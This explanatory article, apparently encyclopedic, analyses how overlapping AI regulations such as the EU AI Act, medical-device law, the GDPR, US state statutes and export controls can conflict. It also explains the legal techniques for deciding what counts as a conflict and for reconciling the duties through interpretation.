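# Conflicting legal obligations in AI regulation and how they can be resolved

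## How one AI system comes under several sets of rules

Conflicting legal obligations in AI regulation are duties from different laws that one developer or user of AI cannot all fulfil, or that work against each other's aims. They arise because no single body of law governs AI. A general AI statute, product-safety law, data-protection law, export controls, trade agreements and military law can all apply to the same system, often in several countries at once. Each of these is a regime, meaning a set of rules with its own purpose, institutions and specialists. Usually the regimes only add to a company's duties, and a company with enough lawyers can comply with them all. When it cannot, a court, a regulator or the company itself has to decide which duty takes priority. Many of the techniques for deciding come from international law, where lawyers developed them for treaties long before anyone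 regulated AI.

A hypothetical company makes software that reads X-rays and flags likely disease. The software is built on a general-purpose model, a large model that another firm developed for many different uses. The company trains its own version on advanced chips subject to US export controls. It sells the product to hospitals in the EU, clinics in the United States and the medical service of an EU country's army, and it has a subsidiary in Shanghai. At least eight sets of rules affect this product.

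### What each regime demands

The EU AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that it covers a technology in every sector. Under the current text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company is a "provider" because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. Each hospital is a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if certain EU safety laws cover it as a product, or as a safety component of one, and require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The provider must then manage risks over the system's whole life, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*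 (2026), set 2 August 2028 as the start date of these duties for products such as this one. The firm that supplies the underlying model has separate duties, such as documenting its training data and respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers.

Medical-device law is sectoral, meaning that it covers one type of product. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires a "manufacturer" to produce clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as intended. Under the regulation's Rule 11, which Lexaris reproduces, software that informs a diagnosis belongs at least in risk class IIa, and in class III if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is a certification organisation designated by a government, must examine the product.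 This requirement also makes the X-ray system high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its Artificial Intelligence Board explain the link in joint guidance, MDCG (2025), and warn that the two laws' terms do not match. The "manufacturer" under device law is the "provider" under the AI Act, but the "user" under device law is the radiologist at the screen, while the "deployer" under the AI Act is normally the hospital.

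Data-protection law applies wherever the company or a hospital handles information about identifiable patients. In the EU this means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal ground for every use of personal data and a stricter one for health data. The AI Act leaves these duties in place, with narrow exceptions. The GDPR also lets member states add their own rules. In *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health*, Schmidt, Schutte and colleagues (2024) found that France, Germany and Malta had all done so for health data. A company that trains on scans from several EU countries therefore faces more than one set of data rules.

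For the American clinics, state law matters as well as federal law. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe a Colorado statute, the first comprehensive one for the private sector. It requires developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination by AI. As of October 2025, a task force was still reworking it. California instead passed about 17 narrower laws.

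Under US export controls, anyone shipping certain advanced chips to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department, even a foreign company that already owns the chips. Moving a server from Frankfurt to Shanghai could therefore require a US licence. The Shanghai subsidiary is a Chinese company and has the same duties as any other. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, it needs separate consent to handle medical data, and it must generally satisfy one of several conditions before sending personal data abroad, even to its own parent. China also has blocking rules that let the government forbid compliance with specified foreign laws.

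Trade agreements and the law of war impose duties on states. Some recent trade agreements bar a government from demanding a product's source code as a condition of market access, which would matter to the company if a foreign regulator wanted to inspect its software. The law of war binds the state whose army buys the system. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires that army to care for the wounded of both sides without discrimination, and its doctors may treat some patients before others only for urgent medical reasons. If the doctors use the software to sort casualties, the state is responsible for the result.

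The army contract also means that the AI Act covers only some uses of the product. The Act excludes systems for exclusively military use. If a system is for both civilian and military customers, the provider must comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains outside it. The legislators excluded military uses because they considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military activities, as they explained in the Act's preamble (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

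### Where the rules come from and how far they reach

The eight regimes rest on several kinds of legal source. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Custom is practice that states follow because they regard it as law, and it can bind states that never signed an agreement. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act or the GDPR, applies directly to companies and people in every member state. Member states must turn an EU directive into national law before it binds companies and people. A statute comes from a national legislature or, as in Colorado, from a state legislature.

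A licence condition is a term that an authority attaches to a permission. It is the narrowest of these sources because it binds only the holder, but it can be the most specific rule the company faces. For example, an export licence can specify the building where the chips must stay, while a statute may cover exports in general.

Much of the other material a compliance officer handles is not legally binding. The joint guidance on medical devices includes a notice that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. Moss, Glicksberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI regulation in health care*, counted 240 policies on health AI, including statutes, agency guidance and voluntary standards, from more than a hundred issuing bodies. They rated only 22 as high-impact. That rating is rough, since two independent reviewers who repeated it on a sample agreed with the original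 in about 60 per cent of cases. Ten of the 22 set conditions on when and how anyone may use AI in health care, and nine of those ten came from US states. The rules that most affect the company's American business are therefore likely to differ from state to state.

Countries once applied their laws mainly within their own territory, but several of the regimes here include extraterritorial rules, which cover conduct abroad on various grounds. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever its head office is. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it. A clinic in Ohio that ran the software on scans from a Dutch hospital and sent back the results would therefore be covered, even if it had never sold anything in Europe. Export controls depend on the origin of the goods, so a chip from the US remains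 subject to US rules after it has left the country and changed hands. Chambers notes that US state laws may apply to systems in use in the EU if the provider has its headquarters in the state concerned, in which case the company would have to meet both the state's rules and the EU's for the same hospital.

A company with one AI product can come under several sets of rules, because its market, supply chain, place of incorporation or customers can each be enough for some government to apply its rules. Faveri and colleagues report that firms working across borders often cannot tell whether a particular state or provincial rule applies to them.

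### Why the rules overlap

One AI system comes under several sets of rules partly because older laws are worded broadly. Schmidt and colleagues screened more than 26,000 policy records and found 141 binding policies that apply to AI in health in the EU and ten European countries. None were national rules specifically on AI. Apart from the AI Act, they were laws on data, products, innovation, health and human rights, which cover AI because it uses data or is part of a product. This suggests that repealing the AI Act would leave most of the overlap in place, though the study's count doesn't measure how often these laws conflict.

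The fullest account of how separate bodies of rules come to conflict is about international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, put the subject on its programme in 2000 under the title "Risks ensuing from the fragmentation of international law". In 2002 it softened the title to refer to "difficulties arising from the diversification and expansion" of that law, and set up a study group. The group finished in 2006 with a long study and a short list of conclusions. Its chairman, the Finnish jurist Martti Koskenniemi, wrote the study and took sole responsibility for the contents, while the members drew up the conclusions together.

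*Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006) starts from the fact that the world has no general legislature. States make treaties one problem at a time, in groups that differ from treaty to treaty. Trade officials negotiate trade law, and environment officials negotiate environmental law. Each field then develops its own principles, experts and "ethos". The specialists work in "relative ignorance of legislative and institutional activities in the adjoining fields", which leads to conflicts.

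His example is the MOX Plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield in England whose effects on the sea led to a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom. Three sets of rules covered the same facts: the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a regional treaty on the North-East Atlantic, and European Community law. Each had its own procedure for settling disputes, and the matter came up in all three. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed that rights under different treaties exist separately even when they are identical, because each treaty's context and purpose could lead to a different reading.

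The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), the group's shorter document, attributes such differences to what people in a plural society want, not to bad drafting. It holds that a law that ignored these differences would be unacceptable. The rules for the X-ray system differ for the same reason. Device regulators care whether the software misses tumours, while export officials care who ends up with the chips. Neither office has much reason to think about the other's rules, and merging the two sets would serve neither purpose.

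Some overlaps in AI law are deliberate, though. The EU's legislators knew that medical devices already had their own regulation. They applied the AI Act as well because, in their view, device law did not deal with risks peculiar to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, but they let companies include the new paperwork in the old. The industry association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had asked for a single pathway under device law and had not got one. China's blocking rules are an even clearer case of deliberate overlap, since China wrote them with foreign laws in mind. Koskenniemi allows for something like this when he writes that new rules often develop precisely to depart from existing ones.

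### States and firms

The Commission chose the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 as a common framework for handling such conflicts. The Convention governs how states interpret their treaties and decide which takes priority. This made sense because practically all the specialised regimes the Commission examined rest on treaties, so the same rules cover them all. Koskenniemi offered the study as a "toolbox" for reasoning towards a decision. It has no ready-made answers for a case like the MOX Plant, and the group left aside the question of which court should decide.

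These tools were made for states. Of the eight regimes in the example, only trade agreements and the law of war consist mainly of obligations between states, and neither places a treaty duty on the company. The company must instead comply with EU regulations, American and Chinese statutes, and perhaps a licence. In most AI conflicts, too, a firm faces rules it cannot reconcile, and those rules come from national or EU law.

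The difference matters in practice because states can renegotiate their conflicting obligations with each other. Koskenniemi notes that courts have rarely ruled on conflicts between treaties, and thinks this is partly because governments prefer to negotiate. The company cannot renegotiate the Medical Devices Regulation with Brussels or the chip rules with Washington. It can apply for a licence, redesign the product, challenge a rule in court, leave a market, or break one of the laws and accept the penalty.

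Even so, there is good reason to carry the techniques over, because most legal systems have some version of the maxims that the specific rule prevails over the general one and the later over the earlier. International lawyers have also borrowed in the other direction. In 1953 the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks proposed that states treat clashes between treaties much as courts treat clashes between the laws of different countries, and Koskenniemi agrees that the splitting of international law into specialised regimes is "not too different" from its older division into national legal systems.

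How well the analogy works depends on whether the two laws belong to the same legal order. Within a single legal order, the firm is often better placed than a state would be under international law, because domestic systems have firmer hierarchies and courts with the authority to apply them. If the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation conflict, the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of both. If a Colorado statute conflicts with a federal one, American courts can apply preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. No court has authority over both a US export licence and a Chinese prohibition. There is no common legislature either, so the maxim that the later law prevails loses most of its force, because it presupposes a lawmaker revising its own rules, which neither government was doing.

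## What counts as a conflict between two legal duties

A company subject to a US licence condition and a Chinese prohibition may be unable to obey both, or may merely find it expensive to do so. Lawyers have to settle which is the case before they apply a rule of priority, because such a rule sets one of the laws aside. If they find conflicts too readily, they set aside laws that the company could have obeyed, and if they find them too rarely, some companies will have to break one of the laws without a legal rule for choosing which.

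For two rules to conflict, both must also cover the facts and bind the person concerned, according to the conclusions of Koskenniemi's study group. Some apparent conflicts in AI regulation do not meet this condition. For example, the AI Act cannot conflict with military law over an army's own use of the X-ray software, because the Act excludes that use.

### Strict and broad conflict

To define conflicts exactly, let O(p) mean that the law requires p, and P(p) that the law expressly permits p. The sign ¬ means "not", so O(¬p) means that the law prohibits p, and P(¬p) that it expressly permits not doing p.

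Two duties O(p) and O(q) are in strict conflict if they bind the same person and that person cannot do both p and q. In the simplest case q is ¬p, meaning one law requires what the other forbids. Broad conflict also includes cases where one law permits what another forbids, and cases where a person can fulfil both duties but fulfilling one defeats the purpose of the other. The examples in the table concern a company whose AI system logs its own operation.

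| First law | Second law | Example | Strict conflict | Broad conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(p) | O(¬p) | Keep the logs for six months; delete them after one month | Yes | Yes |
| O(p) | P(¬p) | Keep the logs for six months; you may delete them after one month | No | Yes |
| O(¬p) | P(p) | Do not share the logs with researchers; you may share them | No | Yes |
| O(p) | O(q), which defeats the aim of O(p) | Keep the logs so that inspectors can read them; encrypt them with a key that only the customer holds | No | Yes |
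| O(p) | O(q), with compatible aims | Keep the logs; publish a summary of the training data | No | No |
| O(p) | O(p) | Both laws say to keep the logs for six months | No | No |

The permission has to be express. If a law permitted everything it did not address, every new prohibition would conflict with all the existing laws that did not address the subject.

In his 1953 article on clashes between treaties, Wilfred Jenks took the strict view that a conflict arises only where a state cannot comply with two treaties at once. He called lesser incompatibilities "divergences", though he accepted that a divergence could still defeat the object of a treaty.

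Erich Vranes argued for a wider definition in *The Definition of 'Norm Conflict' in International Law and Legal Theory* (2006). Under his test, two rules conflict if obeying or using one would necessarily or potentially breach the other. This includes permissions, because a company that uses its permission to share the logs breaches the prohibition. The test still requires a breach of some rule, so it covers the first three rows of the table but not the fourth.

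Koskenniemi goes furthest, finding a conflict wherever "two rules or principles suggest different ways of dealing with a problem". He argues that rules can conflict even if they belong to different fields. The Vienna Convention's article on successive treaties refers to treaties on the "same subject-matter", and some lawyers infer that it doesn't cover a trade treaty and an environmental treaty. Koskenniemi answers that such labels have no legal force. A marine insurer would say a treaty on shipping chemicals by sea is about carriage, and an environmental group would say it is about pollution, so if labels mattered, the existence of a conflict would depend on who was describing the treaty. He prefers the Dutch lawyer E. W. Vierdag's suggestion that two rules concern the same subject if applying them to the same facts gives incompatible results. In AI regulation, likewise, an official may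 treat the movement of a server as a security matter while a privacy regulator treats it as a transfer of personal data, but their rules can still conflict because they apply to the same movement.

Koskenniemi defines conflict so widely because judges choose among possible readings of each rule, and whether the rules are incompatible depends on that choice. The conclusions his group adopted use a narrower definition, under which a conflict exists where two rules "point to incompatible decisions so that a choice must be made". This describes the position of a judge, and it helps explain why lawyers disagree about permissions. In the third row, a company can avoid trouble by not sharing its logs. But if a company has shared them, a judge hearing its case must rule that the sharing was lawful or that it was not.

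### For and against the strict view

The strict definition is easier to apply because it depends on what a person can do. It also leaves as much legislation in force as possible. Koskenniemi's definition, taken literally, would cover most overlaps in AI regulation, since a device regulator and a data-protection authority will nearly always suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. He also concedes that a tribunal can do little when the objectives of two treaties clash but their obligations do not. A finding of conflict in the fourth row may therefore lead to no remedy.

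The main objection to the strict view is that it lets every prohibition override every permission. Suppose that an old, general statute forbids hospitals to share patients' scans, and the legislature later passes a specific statute allowing them to share scans with AI developers. On the strict view the two don't conflict, because a hospital can obey both by sharing nothing. The maxims that favour the later and the more specific law therefore don't apply, and the old prohibition overrides the statute passed to relax it. This is a serious defect, because legislatures often pass laws in order to permit something.

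Vranes's definition avoids that result without treating every difference of policy as a conflict, so it is better for a court that has to decide which law governs. The strict definition matters more to a developer because it identifies the cases in which the developer will break the law whatever it does.

### How courts test for conflict

In its 2018 judgment in *Wind Tre* (C-54/17 and C-55/17), the EU's Court of Justice held that other EU rules conflict with the directive on unfair commercial practices only if they impose duties that are incompatible with it and leave companies no room for manoeuvre. A mere difference between the rules is not enough. Wind Tre and Vodafone had sold SIM cards in Italy with internet and voicemail services already switched on, and charged customers who didn't switch them off. The Italian competition authority fined both companies under the directive, which gives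 way to more specific EU rules if the two conflict. The Court therefore had to decide whether telecoms law applied instead. It found that the telecoms rules imposed no incompatible duties, so the competition authority could act.

American courts have both a strict test and a broad one for deciding whether federal law displaces state law. The strict test, whether it is impossible to comply with both laws, comes from *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). California barred the sale of avocados with less than 8 per cent oil. Federal rules for Florida growers based ripeness on picking date, size and weight, and some avocados that met the federal standard failed California's. The Supreme Court upheld the California rule by five votes to four, because the growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it contained enough oil. The Court said that complying with both laws would be impossible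 if federal law banned avocados with more than 7 per cent oil and state law banned those with less than 8.

The broad test dates from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Under it, a state law is preempted if it is an obstacle to achieving the full purposes of Congress, even if a company could obey both laws. This corresponds to the fourth row of the table. Both tests are also relevant to whether federal law preempts state AI laws.

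The Supreme Court also chose a strict test for conflicts with foreign law. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers faced an American antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to restrict the insurance available in the United States. They replied that British law allowed their conduct. The Court held, by five votes to four, that there was no "true conflict", because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American law forbade. The case involved a permission and a prohibition, as in the third row. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that lawyers ordinarily speak of a conflict of laws whenever two countries' laws differ on the point at issue. The case matters mainly for comity, a court's restraint out of respect for another state's laws and interests.

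In all three cases, a strict test meant that more law applied to the companies. The Italian operators had to answer to the competition authority, the Florida growers had to meet California's standard, and the reinsurers had to defend themselves in an American court. If a developer claims that two AI laws contradict each other, a court will probably look for a way for the developer to obey both, and it is unlikely to count the expense of doing so as a conflict.

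### Whether a company that could leave the market faces a conflict

Most duties in AI regulation are conditional, applying if a company sells, uses or exports a system. When one law requires sellers to do something and another forbids them to do it, a company can nearly always obey both by not selling. By pure logic, then, the two duties do not strictly conflict.

The US Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). Karen Bartlett had suffered severe burn-like injuries from sulindac, a generic painkiller, and a New Hampshire jury awarded her about $21 million. State law in effect required the manufacturer to make the drug safer or strengthen its warning, but federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change the formula or the label. The appeals court held that the manufacturer could have complied with both laws by no longer selling sulindac. The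 Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that a company does not have to stop acting altogether to satisfy both laws, because otherwise it would hardly ever be impossible to comply with both. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the manufacturer could either leave the market or stay and pay damages as a cost of doing business.

The majority's view is persuasive within one legal order, because a legislature that sets up a procedure for approving a product presumably wants someone to be able to sell it. The argument is weaker between countries. No government promises foreign companies that its rules will be compatible with those of their home countries, and a government may be content to see a product withdrawn.

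A company may also still face the conflict after it leaves the European market. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, note that the provider of a high-risk system must keep its declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after the sale. A company that stopped selling in Europe would still have that duty for the systems it had already sold.

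Several of the companies that spoke to Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* were limiting or avoiding high-risk AI, even where this lost them business. Their reasons were uncertainty and paperwork, not two duties that they could not both fulfil.

A company often has a less drastic option, such as shipping two versions of a product when one country requires a label on AI-generated images and another forbids it. The difficult cases arise when both laws govern the same object or act, such as one server, one set of logs or one trained model.

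### One incident, three deadlines

Duties to report incidents can accumulate without conflicting. Suppose a large American developer builds a system on its own frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) and sells it to ambulance services to rank emergency calls. The developer loses control of the model, ambulances arrive late, and patients suffer serious injuries in Buffalo, Fresno and Lyon. The developer establishes all this at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 February 2028.

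New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives them 15 days from discovery. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.

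The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The Act lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, so the example is set in 2028.

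New York requires the developer to report within 72 hours of discovery, which means by 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 February. California and the EU both set an outer limit of 360 hours, so the developer must report to those authorities by 22 February at the latest. If it reports to all three within 72 hours, it meets every outer limit. The EU also demands prompt reporting, which is another reason to report early.

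Particular facts can shorten the deadlines. If a patient dies, the EU limit falls to ten days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires a report within 24 hours, which is sooner than New York's deadline. None of this creates a strict conflict, because a developer can meet every deadline by reporting before the earliest one. A conflict would also require a time before which the developer may not report. If a court order forbade the developer to disclose anything for 96 hours, the developer would have to wait at least 96 hours and also report within 72, which is impossible.

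A lawyer might still argue that there is a broad conflict (the second row of the table), because California permits developers to take 15 days and New York does not. This argument fails because SB 53 sets a deadline and does not expressly give developers a right to use all 15 days.

The remaining problem is duplication, since the developer must check three definitions, file with three authorities, and send the first report when it knows least. Koskenniemi describes a similar accumulation of treaty duties in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* case of 2000. The arbitrators rejected Japan's argument that a 1993 convention on tuna displaced the general UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They held that both applied, and that one act can violate obligations under more than one treaty. Similarly, a developer that reported nothing would breach all three AI laws.

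As of December 2026, neither New York's duty nor the EU's high-risk rules have begun to apply. A separate EU duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Graux and colleagues explain that these providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Act requires them to report without undue delay but doesn't set a number of days.

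Legislators can also remove a duplicate duty themselves. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so if the X-ray software injured a patient, the manufacturer would report the injury only under medical-device law.

### What studies of AI law have found

Four studies have examined how AI rules fit with each other or with related laws. Each covers only the EU or only Canada, where one would expect fewer contradictions than between rival powers.

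In a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux and colleagues compared the AI Act with the GDPR, the Data Act, the Digital Services Act, cybersecurity law and other EU legislation through legal analysis and a literature review. They sorted the interactions into overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies. None of these categories is the same as strict conflict, and most of the problems they describe are duplication or uncertainty. For instance, a public body that uses certain high-risk systems must assess their effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act, and often on data protection under the GDPR as well. The two assessments differ in scope, procedure and supervising authority, but the body can carry out both. Graux and colleagues recommend standard templates to reduce the repetition, which would make little sense if the duties were incompatible.

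The authors are more worried about the number of regulators. Regulators with different priorities can interpret the same laws differently, and the authors see a "clear risk of contradiction" between the regulators' positions. Regulators could then issue conflicting instructions under two compatible statutes. The study cannot show how often this happens because the authors finished it in September 2025, when much of the AI Act did not yet apply.

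*The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (Hacker, 2024), an earlier legal analysis, covered selected digital laws as well as finance, health care and the car industry. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that commissioned it, summarised the results in *Implementation of the AI Act*. In health care, Hacker found "contradictory requirements", which could slow the spread of tools such as cancer-detection software because approval bodies are already short of capacity. Online platforms may have to analyse the same risks under two laws. The rules fit together better in finance, where banks that follow EU guidelines on internal organisation already meet the AI Act's requirements for quality management. The summary does not distinguish duties that a company cannot reconcile from duties that are awkward to combine, so "contradictory" may well mean conflict only in the broad sense.

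The later study by Hacker and colleagues relied on companies and civil society groups. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They deliberately chose people from different sectors, so the sample gives a range of views but cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work.

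Most of the complaints were about duplicated requirements. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the AI Act's conformity assessment and part of the German rules on banks' risk management at "more or less 90%". A representative of the software company SAP said that reporting duties under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law would often apply to the same incident. Companies also complained about definitions. BMW said that the AI Act and the GDPR define "biometric data" differently, so the same data can fall into different categories. Others said the two laws clash over using sensitive data to test for bias.

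Medical-device law requires clinical evidence before a product receives its CE mark, the sign that it meets EU requirements. According to interviewees, the AI Act seems to put the CE mark before the clinical evaluation. If they are right, this is a strict conflict, because a manufacturer cannot comply with both rules. But Hacker and colleagues say only that the AI Act "suggests" this sequence, and the Act's article on real-world testing leaves the testing rules in product law intact. It is more likely that the AI Act is unclear about clinical trials.

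In the only study to count conflicts, Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, went through Canada's federal rules and those of Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia line by line and extracted 127 requirements. He found 23 overlapping requirements and two potential conflicts. In the first, federal rules call for outside reviewers while Ontario emphasises internal governance, but an organisation can have both. In the second, Quebec's rules cover some low-risk systems on which federal rules impose few requirements, but an organisation can follow Quebec's. Neither is a strict conflict, and arguably neither is a broad one. Etemad concludes that the requirements are "predominantly additive".

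The count warrants caution. Etemad's company publishes a framework for meeting all the requirements together, which gives it an interest in finding them compatible. British Columbia's principles are not binding, and Ontario's AI provisions still await regulations. Etemad himself attributes the lack of major conflicts partly to the early stage of provincial regulation. More detailed rules would give organizations less flexibility in how they comply.

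His paper also gives an example, based on different definitions of fairness, of how a strict conflict could arise between two laws whose wording is not contradictory. Suppose that the X-ray software examines 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that 500 in the first group are ill but only 200 in the second. In both groups it detects 80 per cent of the people who are ill, and 80 per cent of its alarms are correct. It therefore raises 400 correct alarms and 100 false ones in the first group, and 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones in the second. The false alarms affect 20 per cent of the 500 healthy people in the first group, but only 5 per cent of the 800 in the second.

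If one law required a system's alarms to be equally reliable for two groups, and another required equal rates of false alarms and of missed cases across those groups, no imperfect system could comply with both while the groups had different rates of illness. According to Etemad, Canadian regulations don't tell organisations which measure of fairness to use, so for now an organisation can choose one and justify it.

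## Interpreting two laws so that both can be obeyed

If a law doesn't specify which measure of fairness it requires, a company can choose one that also satisfies a second law. Lawyers do something similar in harmonious interpretation, where they read two rules, if the wording allows, as one compatible set of duties. They try this before any rule of priority, because if it works there is no conflict to resolve and both laws stay in force. Conclusion 4 of Koskenniemi's study group states that rules bearing on the same issue should, as far as possible, "give rise to a single set of compatible obligations".

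### How it works

The lawyer first works out which meanings each text can support. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreting a treaty starts with the ordinary meaning of its words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Courts read statutes in broadly the same way. The lawyer then looks for a reading of each law that lets one person obey both. If several combinations work, the purposes of the two laws help the lawyer choose. If none works, the laws conflict and the lawyer needs another technique.

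Suppose one law requires a company to keep an AI system's logs for six months, and the logs contain users' names. A second law requires the company to delete personal data once it no longer needs the data. Complying with the first law can count as a need, so the company can keep the logs for six months and obey both laws. If the second law instead sets a one-month limit for personal data, the company can't use that argument to keep the names. It may still be able to obey both laws if "logs" can mean a record of what the system did, because it could then remove the names after a month and keep the rest. But if the second law requires the company to delete all system logs after a month, no interpretation lets it obey both, because a judge who read "one month" as "six months" would be rewriting the law.

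Courts accept this limit. In *Impact* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must read national law in line with EU directives as far as they can, but that this duty does not justify a reading that contradicts the national law's wording. Koskenniemi's group likewise presumes that treaties are in harmony unless the ordinary methods of interpretation lead to another result.

### Which outside treaties count

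Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider other relevant international law that applies "in the relations between the parties". Lawyers call this systemic integration. According to the study group, interpreters should presume that states rely on custom and general principles of law for questions their treaty doesn't answer, and that the states did not intend to act against generally recognised principles.

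The International Court of Justice applied the article in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The US Navy had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the United States justified the attacks under a 1955 treaty with Iran that allowed each side to take measures necessary to protect its essential security interests. The Court read this clause in the light of the general law on the use of force, so the attacks had to qualify as self-defence. The Court found that they did not.

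Using one treaty to interpret another is harder because different states join different treaties. "The parties" in Article 31(3)(c) can mean all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, or only the parties to the dispute. The difference mattered in *EC-Biotech* (2006), in which the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The European side asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) panel to consider the Convention on Biological Diversity and its protocol on biosafety. The United States had joined neither, and Canada and Argentina had not ratified the protocol.

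The panel held that "the parties" meant all WTO members, so it had no duty to consider either treaty. It did not see why a state would agree to have its obligations interpreted in light of rules it had chosen not to accept. It added that it could still consult such treaties, like dictionaries, as evidence of what words ordinarily mean.

Koskenniemi's longer study criticised this view before the final ruling, because the panel's confidential interim report had leaked. Two large treaties almost never have identical membership, so on the panel's reading, WTO panels would have to consider fewer outside treaties as the WTO gained members. He thought it should be enough for both sides in the dispute to have joined the outside treaty. A 2006 trade-law blog post, *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link*, pointed out that the group's agreed conclusions were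 more ambiguous. They call an outside treaty particularly relevant where "parties to the treaty under interpretation" have also joined it, without specifying whether all of them must have joined.

A drawback of Koskenniemi's approach is that the same WTO rule could mean different things between different pairs of members. The approach also would not have helped the Europeans against the United States, which had joined neither treaty. In 2011, in the dispute over Airbus subsidies, the WTO's Appellate Body called for balancing a member's other obligations against a consistent reading for all members, which left the question open. The question matters less for trade agreements between two countries, including those with clauses on source code, because both tests give the same answer.

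### Whether interpretation hides a choice between values

In her separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had invoked treaty interpretation "to displace the applicable law". She thought it had replaced the clause the two states had agreed on with the law on the use of force. Her objection applies more widely, because a court usually has to narrow one law to make it compatible with another, and in doing so it may decide whose interests matter more while appearing only to explain what words mean.

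*Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) is an American example. Employers had required workers to take disputes to arbitration individually. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce such agreements, while the National Labor Relations Act protects workers' "concerted activities". The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the laws did not conflict, because it read "concerted activities" as not including group lawsuits. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the term did include them, and that if the two laws conflicted, the labour law should prevail because it was later and more specific. Because the majority found no conflict, it did not have to apply priority rules, under which the employers might have lost.

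One reply is that rules of priority involve similar choices, because which of two laws is more specific often depends on how the subject is described. Harmonious interpretation at least keeps both laws in force, and a legislature that dislikes the result can amend the wording. Judges also have to justify each reading from the text, so others can check their reasoning, as Ginsburg did. These points suggest that the technique is no worse than the alternatives, although it isn't neutral. The risk is greatest when the narrowed law protects people outside the dispute. Koskenniemi's group recognised this risk for treaties and concluded that reconciling them should not undermine the substantive rights of the parties or of third-party beneficiaries.

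### Testing a hiring system for racial bias

Some of the companies Hacker and colleagues interviewed in 2025 said that the AI Act and the GDPR clash over using sensitive data to test for bias. Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. From 2 December 2027, the company must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to correct them. In one test, the system shortlists 260 of 800 white applicants (32.5 per cent) and 40 of 200 Black applicants (20 per cent). The company can find this gap only if it knows the applicants' race. But Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies.

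On a narrow reading, the AI Act might require only the bias checks that the company can do without racial data. The company could then obey both laws, but it would often miss bias, which would defeat the purpose of checking. Guessing applicants' race from their names would not avoid Article 9 of the GDPR, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 (C-184/20) that it also covers data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts.

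The alternative is to read the AI Act's duty broadly and use one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. One is explicit consent, but people must give it freely, and applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Another, in Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of "substantial public interest", but only under an EU or national law that is proportionate and includes safeguards for the people concerned. In 2023 the Dutch scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the GDPR prohibited this kind of testing in many circumstances.

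Article 10(5) of the AI Act's original 2024 text provided such a basis. It allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Recital 70, in the Act's preamble, linked this permission to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. But Article 10(5) did not cover the employer that uses the hiring system, or anyone whose system is not high-risk.

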